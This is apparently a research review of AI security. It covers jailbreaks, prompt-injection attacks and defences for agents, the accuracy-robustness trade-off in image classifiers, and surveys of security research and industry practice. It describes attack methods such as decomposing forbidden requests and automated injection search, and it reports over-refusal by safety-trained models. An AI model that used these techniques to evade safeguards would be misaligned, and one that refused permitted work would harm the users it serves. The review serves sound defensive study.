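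Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context, while an image classifier must avoid calling a cat guacamole and still recognise real guacamole. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can break a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions, and that there are many ways to express the same dangerous knowledge.

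Some companies hope that several layers of safeguards will make failures rare enough. According to the paper, such systems do protect users, but complicated and secret defences are hard for outsiders to test, so serious weaknesses may go unnoticed.

The last opposing view is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues concede that this may be true of typical attacks, but they see almost no improvement against the strongest ones. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its argument. A company that mostly faces copied or careless attacks benefits if those fail more often, but it gains much less against a determined attacker who needs only one success.

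Many of these negative results come from a small, overlapping group of researchers. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the 2018 and 2020 re-tests, the study of 12 defences and the position paper. This is a reason for caution about the group's general conclusions, but not about the individual attacks, since a working attack refutes a claim that none exists.

### A defence that did better

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), a study of how developers train agents to resist prompt injection, gives some grounds for optimism. Developers often run an automated attack program, collect the attacks that work and train the agent on them. The researchers first tested whether a more successful attack program produces a more secure agent.

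In a test with a small model, Qwen3-4B, one program succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while another succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. New attacks hijacked the agent in up to 19 of 40 test cases after reinforcement learning on the larger collection of attacks, compared with 11 of 40 for the smaller collection. The larger collection also did worse in two of three other comparisons.

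This suggests that thousands of extra attacks need not help. It is weak evidence that they make an agent worse, because the other three comparisons differed by only one or two cases out of 40. The researchers attribute the result to the programs repeatedly rewording the same few tricks. They can't show that this was the only cause, and they have not checked their automatic measure of variety against human judgment.

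PIPETTE tries to fix this in two stages:

1. A language model describes how each successful attack redirected the agent. The system builds a catalogue of these strategies and gives the attack program an extra reward for a success that the catalogue can't explain.
2. The system trains the agent on the resulting attacks. Before acting, the agent has to check whether the text it has just read contains instructions, and whether each planned action serves the user's request. The training also rewards it for finishing the user's task, so that it doesn't learn to give up whenever something looks suspicious.

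The researchers then used two search programs that rewrote an attack each time it failed, with up to about 250 attempts per case. The table shows each program's success rate across the 40 cases.

| Model | No added defence | Earlier trained defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5% and 17.5% | 2.5% and 12.5% (MetaSecAlign) | 0% and 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40% and 70% | 15% and 30% (SecOPD) | 2.5% and 5% |
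| GPT-OSS-20B | Not tested | 50% and 92.5% (Instruction Hierarchy, built into the model) | 5% and 10% |

The drop from 92.5% to 10% on GPT-OSS-20B is far too large to be chance. OpenAI had already trained this open model to give trusted instructions priority (the Instruction Hierarchy). The agents also completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as before, or slightly more. The test cases were not easy, since Zorz notes that the researchers chose cases where simple attacks had already worked on an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

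The remaining failure rate is much less certain. Even if the 40 cases were a random sample, four successes would be compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 24%. The models were also far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

A larger doubt is that the attacks may have been too weak. The more successful search program used a method from the study of 12 defences, but He and colleagues ran it with a small attacker model of 4 billion parameters. It beat MetaSecAlign in only 12.5% of cases, compared with 96% in the earlier study. The two studies may have used different versions of that defence, and the Llama model was hard to hijack even without protection, perhaps because it often fails at tasks of any kind. Still, a test in which MetaSecAlign looks fairly secure can't show that PIPETTE would survive a stronger attack.

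The search programs also had no information about how PIPETTE works beyond what they learned from the agent's responses, and no human attackers took part. Knowledge of MELON's design raised the success rate of attacks against it from 76% to 95%. PIPETTE also collects its attacks from the original model in a single round. It does not run new attacks on the agent as it improves, the step that made adversarial training work for images. He and colleagues acknowledge that this could miss weaknesses that appear only in the finished agent, and leave repeated rounds to future work.

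## Does making a model more secure make it less accurate?

With present methods, making a model more secure usually makes it less accurate. Image classifiers trained to resist attacks get fewer ordinary images right than similar networks trained in the usual way. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is avoidable. Some have constructed tasks on which no classifier can be both very accurate and resistant to attack. Others argue that real photographs are different, and that the loss comes from poor training methods or too little data.

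### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented a task for which they could prove the conflict. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two kinds of features:

- One strong feature equals the label with probability p and has the opposite sign otherwise. Let p be 0.95.
- Each of d weak features follows a bell curve with mean ηy and variance 1. Let η be 3/√d.

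With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03, and a classifier that uses only one of them is right 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. The sign of the average therefore gives the right label 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

Now let an attacker change every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06. Shifting each weak feature by that much against the label moves the mean of the average from 0.03 to −0.03, three standard deviations on the wrong side. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign. (This holds whenever 2η is below 1, which here means more than 36 weak features.)

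| Classifier | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

A cleverer combination of the features can't escape the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier has an accuracy of at least 1 − δ, and the attacker can change each feature by 2η or more, then

robust accuracy ≤ pδ / (1 − p).

Here δ is an error rate, not the attacker's change to the input. For p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.95 × 0.01 / 0.05, so a classifier with 99% accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. At 96% accuracy, the limit is 76%. At 95% accuracy, the limit is also 95%, which a classifier can reach by using only the strong feature.

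The 19% comes from inputs whose features conflict. If the two labels are "cat" and "dog", some inputs have a strong feature that points to a cat and weak features that point to a dog. Without an attacker, nearly all of these inputs are dogs, and they make up 5% of dogs. A classifier that is wrong on 1% of dogs can mislabel at most a fifth of this 5%. An attacker who reverses the weak features of cats makes 95% of cats look exactly like these dogs. The classifier can't tell them apart, so it labels at most a fifth of those cats correctly, which is 19% of all cats. The same argument works with the labels swapped.

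More training data would not help, because the limit applies even to a classifier built from the exact data distribution. But the proof covers only this invented task.

Some experiments on real images fit the theory. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on handwritten digits. With more examples the benefit shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained networks became less accurate than the ordinary ones. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 networks for classifying photographs and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. According to its fitted curve, the change needed to fool a network roughly halves as accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. The networks also differed in design, so this correlation doesn't show that higher accuracy made them easier to fool.

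### Are real images like this?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that accuracy and robustness to attack are not inherently in conflict. They measured the distances between classes in four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Attacks are usually limited to changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, or about 0.031, which is much smaller than that difference.

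Suppose the classes in a set of images are at least 0.212 apart, and a classifier gives each image the label of the nearest class. If an attacker changes a picture of a cat by 0.031, the picture is at most 0.031 away from the cats and at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 away from every other class, so the classifier still labels it a cat. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that if all the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has perfect accuracy and withstands every change up to r. The task of Tsipras and colleagues lacks this separation because the bell curves of its two classes overlap.

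The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not how to train it. Measuring an image's distance to the cats requires knowing every possible picture of a cat, and a new photograph of a cat may be far from all those in the training set. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured a sample of images, not the underlying distribution.

Distances between existing photographs also don't show how far a picture of a cat is from the nearest picture that people would call a dog. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examined 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the team's best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify them. The researchers judged that 727 of the images, about 7% of the test set, no longer showed the labelled object. This figure is rough because there were so few judges,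 but it suggests that perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 isn't a sensible target for such small pictures.

Yang and colleagues blame the loss of accuracy mainly on poor generalisation. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a network given ordinary training was 93.81% accurate on normal images and 0% under attack, while one given adversarial training was 83.51% accurate on normal images and 43.51% under attack. On its training images, however, the second network was 99.84% accurate, and about 93% under attack. Much of its resistance to attack did not carry over to new images.

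They then added dropout, a standard technique for improving a network's performance on new data by randomly switching off parts of it during training. On photographs of house numbers, one robust method reached 95.19% accuracy with dropout, compared with 92.39% without it and 96.66% for ordinary training. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller. On handwritten digits, adversarial training left accuracy at about 99% and raised robust accuracy from 59.83% to 97.21% in the smaller of two networks.

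These results show that better training can recover some of the lost accuracy, but not that it can recover all of it. Tsipras and colleagues had already pointed out that ordinary networks may owe part of their accuracy to non-robust features, even if some other classifier might not need them.

### Would more data help?

In 2016, Papernot and colleagues described a tension between accuracy and resistance to attack when training data are limited. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that, for a simple data distribution, a robust classifier can require far more training examples than an accurate one, whatever the training algorithm.

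Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, give a more extreme example in which each input has 17 features. The first 16 are +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary table assigns a label to each of their 65,536 combinations. The last is a tiny number whose sign always matches the label. A classifier that uses only this number is perfectly accurate, but an attacker can erase it with a tiny change.

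There is also a perfectly robust classifier, which looks up the other 16 features in the table. But someone with 1,000 training examples has seen at most 1.5% of the table and has to guess the rest, so their robust accuracy is below 51% on average. Each extra feature doubles the size of the table, so the data needed grows exponentially. Unlike in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier here can be both accurate and robust, but nobody could realistically learn it.

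Photographs seem to have something in common with this example. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most, leaving only about 2% of the variation. An ordinary network still classified about 85% of test images correctly from what remained. These faint patterns are predictive but fragile, like the features Ilyas and colleagues described.

They also found that doubling the training data added about 5 percentage points to certified robust accuracy, the share of test images for which they could prove that no change of length 36/255 or less would cause an error. With one network design, they could reach either 93.2% accuracy or 61.7% certified robust accuracy, depending on the loss function, but not both.

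The models may also be too simple to be both accurate and robust, an explanation that *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) attributes to Nakkiran. Prach and Lampert's experiments are evidence against this for CIFAR-10 at its present size, because their robust networks could fit the training images almost perfectly but failed on new ones.

Extra data may not remove the accuracy loss either, even when it improves robust accuracy. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) points to experiments in which adversarial training with more data reduced ordinary accuracy.

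### What robust image classifiers cost now

Bunzel compared 186 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust network in each category and the best ordinary network. The last column compares robust networks with ordinary networks of the same design, which is the fairest measure of how much the defence reduces accuracy.

| Images and budget | Most robust network: accuracy | Most robust network: robust accuracy | Best ordinary network: accuracy | Average loss with the same design |
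|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% | 8.5 points |

If an ordinary network is 96% accurate, a loss of 7.9 points raises its error rate from 4% to about 12%, so ordinary users see about three times as many mistakes. The averages for CIFAR-100 and for the length budget come from only ten and nine networks, respectively, and none of the robust networks is newer than 2024.

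Making a model more secure now reduces its accuracy less than it used to. The average accuracy of robust networks on ImageNet rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024, while the best ordinary accuracy rose only from 87.54% to 91.00%. Developers can also accept less robustness to keep more accuracy. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trained a network on a mixture of unaltered images and attacks of different strengths. It reports 94.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.27% under attack at 8/255. Bunzel lists 96.0% for an ordinary network of that design, so the loss of accuracy was under 2 points.

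How much a loss of accuracy matters depends on how often attacks occur. Yang and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network has an accuracy of 83.51%, compared with 93.81% for their other one. If every mistake counts equally, the robust network gives more correct answers only when attackers supply more than about 19% of the inputs. That threshold is lower if mistakes caused by attackers do more harm than ordinary ones.

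The other major drawback of adversarial training is the computing power it requires. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each training step usually takes nine times as much computation. Their best network, which reached the 73.71% robust accuracy mentioned earlier, trained on 500 million images, about seven-eighths of them artificial. CIFAR-10 itself has 50,000 training images.

Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous record for robust accuracy with 20% less training computation by balancing the size of the network against the amount of data. But their fitted curves level off at around 90%, and they estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips. Their most robust networks needed more than 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of almost a billion. It is a good reason to look for better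 methods, but it doesn't reliably predict how much computation those methods will need.

Certified defences can also be slow to run. Prach and Lampert note that randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an image, usually needs several thousand predictions per input. An adversarially trained network needs only one.

### What hardened language models lose

When security measures make a language model less useful, it is often because the model refuses requests or leaves tasks unfinished. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can make it refuse harmless ones too, which is called over-refusal. For example, a model may decline to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because the question contains the word "kill". *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes two benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench, that consist of harmless requests that sound risky.

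*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that most models refused many ordinary requests after safety training. It compared several training methods on harmful requests and 500 ordinary ones. R2D made models refuse harmful requests much more reliably, but often made them refuse many more ordinary ones too. SafeChain caused fewer unnecessary refusals but gave limited protection.

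Defences against prompt injection can stop an agent from finishing its work. Many filters discard the whole document when they detect an attack, so the agent loses the information the user needed. They also discard harmless documents that they wrongly flag. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 2% of harmless documents and a task requires the agent to read 20. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. If each check takes half a second, the filter also adds 10 seconds to the task.

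Researchers pay less attention to such delays than to lost tasks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) sets three requirements for a good defence, none of which concerns speed. The requirements match the three scores that AgentDojo reports.

The measured loss depends heavily on the tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested defences on open-ended work, where an agent may discover halfway through that it needs another tool. A defence called Tool Filter, which chooses the permitted tools at the start, kept agents useful on the older AgentDojo benchmark but blocked much legitimate work on the new one. Progent, which updates the permissions as the agent works, also did well on AgentDojo but lost a lot of usefulness on AgentDyn.

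Claims that a defence barely reduces usefulness also need testing against strong attacks. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) reported that its own defence provided strong security with little loss of usefulness. *PISmith* (2026) later trained an attack program against seven defences, including DataFilter, and averaged the results over 13 benchmarks. None of the seven both resisted the attacks and preserved the agent's usefulness. Those that left it most useful were generally the easiest to break.

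Still, several defences have cost little in their developers' tests:

- *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a program that cleans retrieved text before the agent reads it. It matched the attack success rate of CaMeL, a defence built into the software around the model, while the agent completed many more tasks.
- *LivePI* (2026) added two layers of protection to an agent running GPT-5.3-Codex. With seven extra rules the attack success rate fell to 0%, and the agent lost little on 123 ordinary tasks. The researchers wrote those rules for the environments in their own test, so the 0% may not carry over to others.
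- *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on its past failures. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the attack success rate fell from 27.08% to 5.56%, while the share of tasks completed without an attack rose from 25% to 43.75%. There are only 16 banking tasks, so the improvement amounts to three of them. The model's scores on four general benchmarks stayed close to the original's.

Two hardened versions of the same model can also differ greatly. *Heads of Security* (2026) compared two with the original GPT-OSS-20B. Without attacks, both completed more AgentDojo tasks than the original (67.0% and 58.5%, against 53.7%). On AgentDyn, one scored 41.7% and the other 18.3%, against the original's 33.7%. On WASP, both scored about 4 points lower than the original without attacks but 17 to 19 points higher under attack, because the injected instructions disrupted their work less often.

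Security training can also have odd side effects. In a test where users asked only for an email summary, a model trained with a method called SecAlign tried to use tools in about 30% of its answers.

### Which costs are unavoidable?

On some tasks, a model provably has to trade accuracy for robustness, and on others it would need an impractical amount of data to achieve both. Nobody has proved that recognising photographs or answering email is either kind of task. The separation argument does not prove the opposite, because it guarantees an accurate and robust classifier only to someone who already knows what every member of each class looks like.

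Present methods for making image classifiers robust measurably reduce their accuracy and require extra computation. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026) still describes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as hard to handle. It lists several techniques that reduce the loss of accuracy, including training on extra unlabelled images and giving more weight to images the network gets wrong.

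The idea that a more secure language model must be less useful is only an assumption. In the experiments, defences caused large losses in usefulness, small losses and a few gains, and no theorem comparable to that of Tsipras and colleagues covers an agent that reads email. The defences that now reduce usefulness least could reduce it more if a stronger attack forces developers to add stricter filters or retrain the model.

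## Is security really studied less than accuracy?

Researchers study security less than accuracy in the sense that almost every machine learning paper tries to show that a method performs well, while only a small minority are about attackers. But there are well over a thousand papers about attackers, and in 2018 and 2019 they made up about a fifth of the most cited work at two leading conferences. The size of the gap depends on whether one counts papers by their subject or by the qualities they claim for their methods.

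### What influential papers praise

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) provide the count most often relevant to this question in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*. They selected 100 of the most cited papers published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 at ICML and NeurIPS, two of the most prestigious machine learning conferences. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and labelled every sentence with the values it expressed, meaning any properties it treated as desirable, such as speed or novelty.

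Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalization (working well on new data or tasks) in 89% and efficiency in 84%. Security and robustness were not among the six most common values. The sixth, novelty, appeared in 77% of the papers.

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* also prints 100 labelled sentences chosen at random, which give a rough idea of how often the two subjects come up. By a hand count, 19 are labelled with performance or accuracy, 13 with robustness and 3 with security. Four of the 13 robustness sentences have no clear connection with attackers (one is about wrong labels in the training data). With so few sentences, the difference between 19 and 13 could easily be due to chance.

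These figures are compatible with the 96% because they count sentences instead of papers. A paper on adversarial examples may mention robustness dozens of times, while a paper on another topic never mentions it. Nearly every paper has at least one sentence about performance.

The 96% figure also needs careful interpretation. The team merged three labels (performance, accuracy and state of the art) into a single performance value and eight into efficiency, but merged none into robustness or security. The performance value also includes performance under attack, since one of its printed example sentences describes a training method with high robust accuracy.

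Labelling of this kind involves a lot of judgement. Pairs of annotators checked 40% of the papers and agreed 87% of the time. That sounds high, but most sentences express only a few of the 75 values on the list, so two people will often agree that a value is absent. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If chance alone would produce 76% agreement, for example, 87% agreement gives a kappa of 0.11 / 0.24, or about 0.46. The team used a variant of this measure and got 0.45, which they call moderate agreement. Its members agreed more closely on which values were more common.

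The exact order of the values is uncertain. An earlier version of the study, in Birhane's thesis *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), ranked generalization third instead of second. A gap of a few points between two common values therefore means little, but the finding that nearly all influential papers praise performance is much more reliable.

The team also trained simple classifiers to find the same values in every ICML and NeurIPS paper from 2008 to 2020. The classifiers recognised performance fairly well, because authors express it in a few obvious words, but did badly on most other values. The team calls most of the resulting estimates unreliable, so they can't supply the missing evidence on security.

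### How many of those papers are about attacks?

The paper's appendix lists the whole sample, and the titles give a different impression from the percentages. By a hand count, at least 11 of the 53 papers from 2018 and 2019 (21%) are about adversarial attacks or defences against them. They include the paper by Ilyas and colleagues on non-robust features, the analysis of randomized smoothing by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, and the study of hidden gradients by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. The older papers in the sample predate the discovery of adversarial examples in deep image classifiers.

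So security was a fashionable subject in those two years, at least among the most-cited papers. Citations are an imperfect measure of attention, since security papers have to cite the defences they break or the attacks they resist. But security papers made up a fifth of the list, which would be unlikely if the subject were neglected.

The same sample shows that research can value both performance and security. All but four of the 100 papers praised performance, including at least seven of the 11 on attacks. A new defence also needs a good performance score.

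Birhane and colleagues also report that 98% of the papers made no reference to potential negative impacts. We can infer almost nothing about interest in security from this figure, because the category covers harm that the research itself might do to society. All 11 papers on attacks are among that 98%, although several of them are entirely about how models fail.

### Counts from larger collections

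Highly cited papers are unusual, so a survey of all the papers a conference accepted is a better guide to how many researchers work on attacks. Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) did this for NeurIPS 2020 in *Adversarial for Good?*. They searched the titles of all 1,918 accepted papers for fragments such as "adversar", "robust", "poison", "steal" and "attack", and found 154 candidates. After inspecting these, they kept 91 in which an attacker tries to interfere with a model or steal it, or a defender tries to prevent that.

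This is 4.7% of the conference's papers, or about one in 21. It is probably an undercount, because the search missed any paper whose title didn't contain the search terms, and the researchers left out attacks on the privacy of training data, such as membership inference. If they found only half of the relevant papers, the true share would still be under 10%.

The remaining 95% were not all about accuracy, since many papers at such conferences prove theorems about training or make it faster. It is also not obvious how large security's share should be. But the count does show that most authors at the conference were working on topics other than security.

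Albert and colleagues criticize the field for treating robustness as good in itself, which is almost the opposite of accusing it of neglect. NeurIPS asked authors that year to describe the broader impact of their work, and 88 of the 91 papers did so. In 62 of them, the authors treated making models robust as a good thing whatever the model was for. Albert and colleagues object that attacks can also protect people, for instance from facial recognition. The field also had sponsors, with military funding for 32 of the 91 papers and industry funding for 28.

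A much larger study looks worse for security at first sight. Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, analysed 226,600 abstracts published between 2013 and 2022. They sorted the values they found into ten categories:

- performance
- novelty
- efficiency
- generalizability
- openness
- simplicity
- understanding
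- integrity, which covers fairness, bias, privacy and ethics
- implications for society
- usability

None of the ten values is security or robustness. But the researchers chose those values after reading only 100 abstracts and then used software to look for them in the rest, so the search could not have found an eleventh.

Security could be missing from the list of popular values in the 100 abstracts even if thousands of papers mention it as a goal. If 2% of all abstracts did, a random sample of 100 would have a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of containing none of them, and a value that appeared once or twice would probably not have made the list. Yet 2% of 226,600 is more than 4,500 papers. The study makes it unlikely that security is a common selling point in computer science, but it can't show whether the subject is small or absent.

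| Study | Collection | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Birhane and colleagues | 100 highly cited papers, 2008–09 and 2018–19 | 96% praise performance |
| Hand count from the same list | The 53 papers from 2018–19 | At least 21% are about attacks or defences |
| Albert and colleagues | 1,918 papers at NeurIPS 2020 | 4.7% are about attacks or defences |
| Jiang and colleagues | 226,600 abstracts, 2013–22 | No category for security among ten |

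The 21% and 4.7% figures are the most useful to compare because both come from classifying papers by subject. The comparison is loose, since they cover different years and different mixes of conferences, but it suggests that papers on attacks were far more common among the most cited papers than among papers in general. We can learn little from either figure about the period since language models became the main concern.

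### Attack papers and defence papers

Defences may also be understudied within security research. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Youqian Zhang, 2026) argues that the field produces too many attacks for the number of defences. This doesn't show whether security is studied less than accuracy, because attack and defence papers are both security research.

Zhang collected 16 reviews of research on AI security and privacy and classified the works they cite. Removing duplicates left 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attack papers for each defence paper. In a further set of 21 surveys, the ratio could be calculated for only 15. It averaged 2.15 and ranged from 0.3 to 5.1.

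The totals are also evidence that researchers do study security. Sixteen reviews together cite 1,162 different papers that propose or test an attack or a defence, and reviews never cite everything. The subject has its own annual conference, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning.

The next table shows where the papers appeared. The figures for preprints and other venues are the totals minus the first two rows.

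| Venue | Attack papers | Defence papers | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security venues | 189 | 90 | 2.10 |
| AI venues | 332 | 297 | 1.12 |
| Preprints and other venues | 123 | 131 | 0.94 |
| Total | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |

More than half of the papers (629 of 1,162) appeared at AI venues, where most authors work on other subjects. Specialist security venues published only 24%. NeurIPS, ICML and two other large AI conferences each published slightly more defence papers than attack papers, while all four leading security conferences published about two to three and a half times as many attacks as defences. Computer vision was the exception among the AI venues, with 4.64 attacks per defence at one of its main conferences and 17 at another, probably because the latter published very few defence papers.

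The overall ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends heavily on which reviews Zhang included. One review, on black-box attacks, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Another, on certified defences, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. With duplicates included, the ratio for all 16 reviews is 1.40. It falls to 1.10 without the black-box review and rises to 1.92 without the certified-defence review. Zhang acknowledges that the counts reflect what reviewers chose to cite, not everything researchers published.

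However, the lean towards attacks is fairly consistent. In Zhang's table, attack papers outnumber defence papers in 12 of the 16 reviews (the text gives 11). The exceptions are mostly reviews of a particular kind of defence, so they would naturally cite more defence papers. Attack and defence papers were about equally common until 2015. Attack papers then became more common, and the gap was widest in 2021. It seems to shrink after 2022, but Zhang warns that reviews take years to catch up with new work.

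### Why there are more attacks

Zhang's main explanation is that attack papers and defence papers have to prove different things. An attack paper needs only one example of a system that fails, perhaps under conditions that suit the attacker. A defence paper has to show that a system withstands every attack anyone might try while remaining accurate and fast enough to use, and a single successful attack can refute that claim.

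In research on gradient inversion, defences can face a higher standard than attacks. When several organisations train a model together without sharing their data, each sends the others only its proposed changes to the weights. An attacker who sees these changes can sometimes reconstruct the training data from them. Attacks work best when a change comes from a single training example, but most people don't train models this way. Researchers can publish an attack that works in this easy case, while a defence has to work in realistic ones.

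Attackers can also publish by trying a known technique on a new model and reporting that it works, as happened with membership inference after the release of the GPT models. Defences look less impressive because readers reasonably expect somebody to break them, given the record of broken defences.

Attacks can also be cheaper to study than defences. A university laboratory can afford the equipment needed to recover details of a neural network from a chip's physical emissions. Preventing this may require redesigning the chip. Companies are better placed to do that, but they often keep their protections secret, so the published record may understate how many defences exist.

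These explanations are plausible, but Zhang infers most of them from remarks in the reviews. The study did not compare how often conferences reject attack papers and defence papers, which would be more direct evidence that the incentives favour attacks.

### Is the imbalance a problem?

Zhang considers two objections. The first is that researchers have to understand how systems fail before they can protect them, so a young field should produce more attacks. Zhang accepts this for new areas but not for adversarial examples or membership inference, which researchers have studied for years. If the field's youth explained the imbalance, the imbalance should also have shrunk as the field grew, but it widened until 2021.

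That last argument is weaker than it looks because the systems under attack changed during the same period, from small image classifiers to large language models. Each change gave researchers new failures to study, so a ten-year-old field can still have mostly new problems.

The second objection is that there are enough ideas for defences but too few engineers turning them into products. Many defences slow a system down, make it less accurate or need new hardware, and more papers won't change that. Zhang largely agrees, and widens the proposal to include deployment, maintenance and better ways for companies to share what they learn. But Zhang still wants more public research on defence, because fixes that a company keeps private don't help anyone else.

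Another problem is that some attack papers do more for security than the defences they break. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen published defences and so stopped other people from relying on them. By Zhang's definitions, their study would most naturally count as one attack paper, and the proposals it broke as thirteen defence papers. A conference could improve the ratio without making anyone safer by accepting more poorly tested defences.

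### Where the shortfall lies

The counts do not show that researchers generally ignore security. They suggest a narrower problem, that security has become a specialist subject while all researchers are expected to consider accuracy. Someone who proposes a new image classifier, for example, is expected to report its accuracy but usually leaves its resistance to attack for other researchers to study in a separate paper.

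Birhane and colleagues found direct signs of this emphasis on accuracy in the way influential papers describe success. The papers measured performance as the average correctness of individual predictions, without discussing that choice, and used words such as "progress" and "improvement" as synonyms for better performance. By that standard, an accurate network is a success even if an attacker can make it misclassify every image.

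None of these studies counted how many papers proposing an ordinary model also tested it against an attacker, which would be the best way to check the claim. The 4.7% at NeurIPS 2020 makes a high figure unlikely, but some authors may run such tests without mentioning them in the title. Developers of large language models do publish attack results alongside capability scores, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI for GPT-6 Sol.

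Defences are the other weak point, and their quality is a much bigger concern than their number. A ratio of 1.24 to 1 is a mild imbalance, but most of the language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues re-tested failed.

Paper counts are poor evidence of what companies do about security. A company can ignore published research on attacks, or protect its models well and publish nothing, so surveys of practitioners are a better guide.

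## Why do researchers and companies put accuracy first?

People who build machine learning systems usually say that security matters, but most of those who have described their work to researchers had done little about attacks on their models. Several explanations could be true at once. Companies may expect too few attacks to justify the cost of a defence, or may have nobody who understands the problem and is responsible for solving it. Accuracy is also easier to measure than security, and may be easier to sell. The evidence is strongest for the low expectation of attacks, followed by the lack of knowledge and responsibility, then the difficulty of measuring security. It is weakest for the commercial explanation, although the theory behind that one is the most developed.

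### Did attacks seem unlikely?

Ignoring attacks can be a sensible business decision. Suppose that a company has a probability p of suffering a successful attack on its model in a given year, that the attack would cost it L, and that a defence would stop a share r of such attacks. The defence pays for itself if

p × r × L > C,

where C is its yearly cost, including the cost of any accuracy it loses. If p is 1%, r is one half and L is $2 million, the company should spend no more than $10,000 a year.

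Good protection can cost far more than that. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about attacks on their models. One, a defence contractor, said a company would need three or four very expensive specialists and would spend millions of dollars a year in total. If protection cost $2 million a year, the company in the example could at best break even, and only if an attack were certain and the defence always stopped it.

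Many practitioners thought attacks were unlikely. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. All 28 said that AI security was important to their business, but only six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst was mainly worried about malware and targeted phishing, and said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

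Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, heard similar doubts in 15 interviews at European start-ups. Seven participants questioned whether real attackers had the motive or the ability to attack their models. One, who worked on medical software, couldn't see what anyone would gain by fooling the model.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, provides the most direct evidence. It found that how much defence an organisation had in place depended on its exposure to threats or on how likely the practitioner thought it was to become a target. The interviews by Mink and colleagues fit this pattern. Only the defence contractor recalled a task that explicitly required protection against such attacks, and this contractor reported seeing them "all the time".

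Investing in defences may also lead an organisation to notice more attacks, which could explain part of the link in the survey. Companies without defences may have underestimated the threat because they weren't looking for it. None of the 21 people in Mink's study monitored their models for attacks. A participant in Bieringer's study said that poisoning wasn't really a concern because the company hadn't seen much of it, although its product let users upload images and a backdoor would have been hard to notice. Another participant, who worked in cybersecurity, had seen many criminals exploit gaps in AI systems, probably without knowing that researchers had a name for it. Neglecting security may therefore have been reasonable given what companies believed, but they had little evidence for those beliefs.

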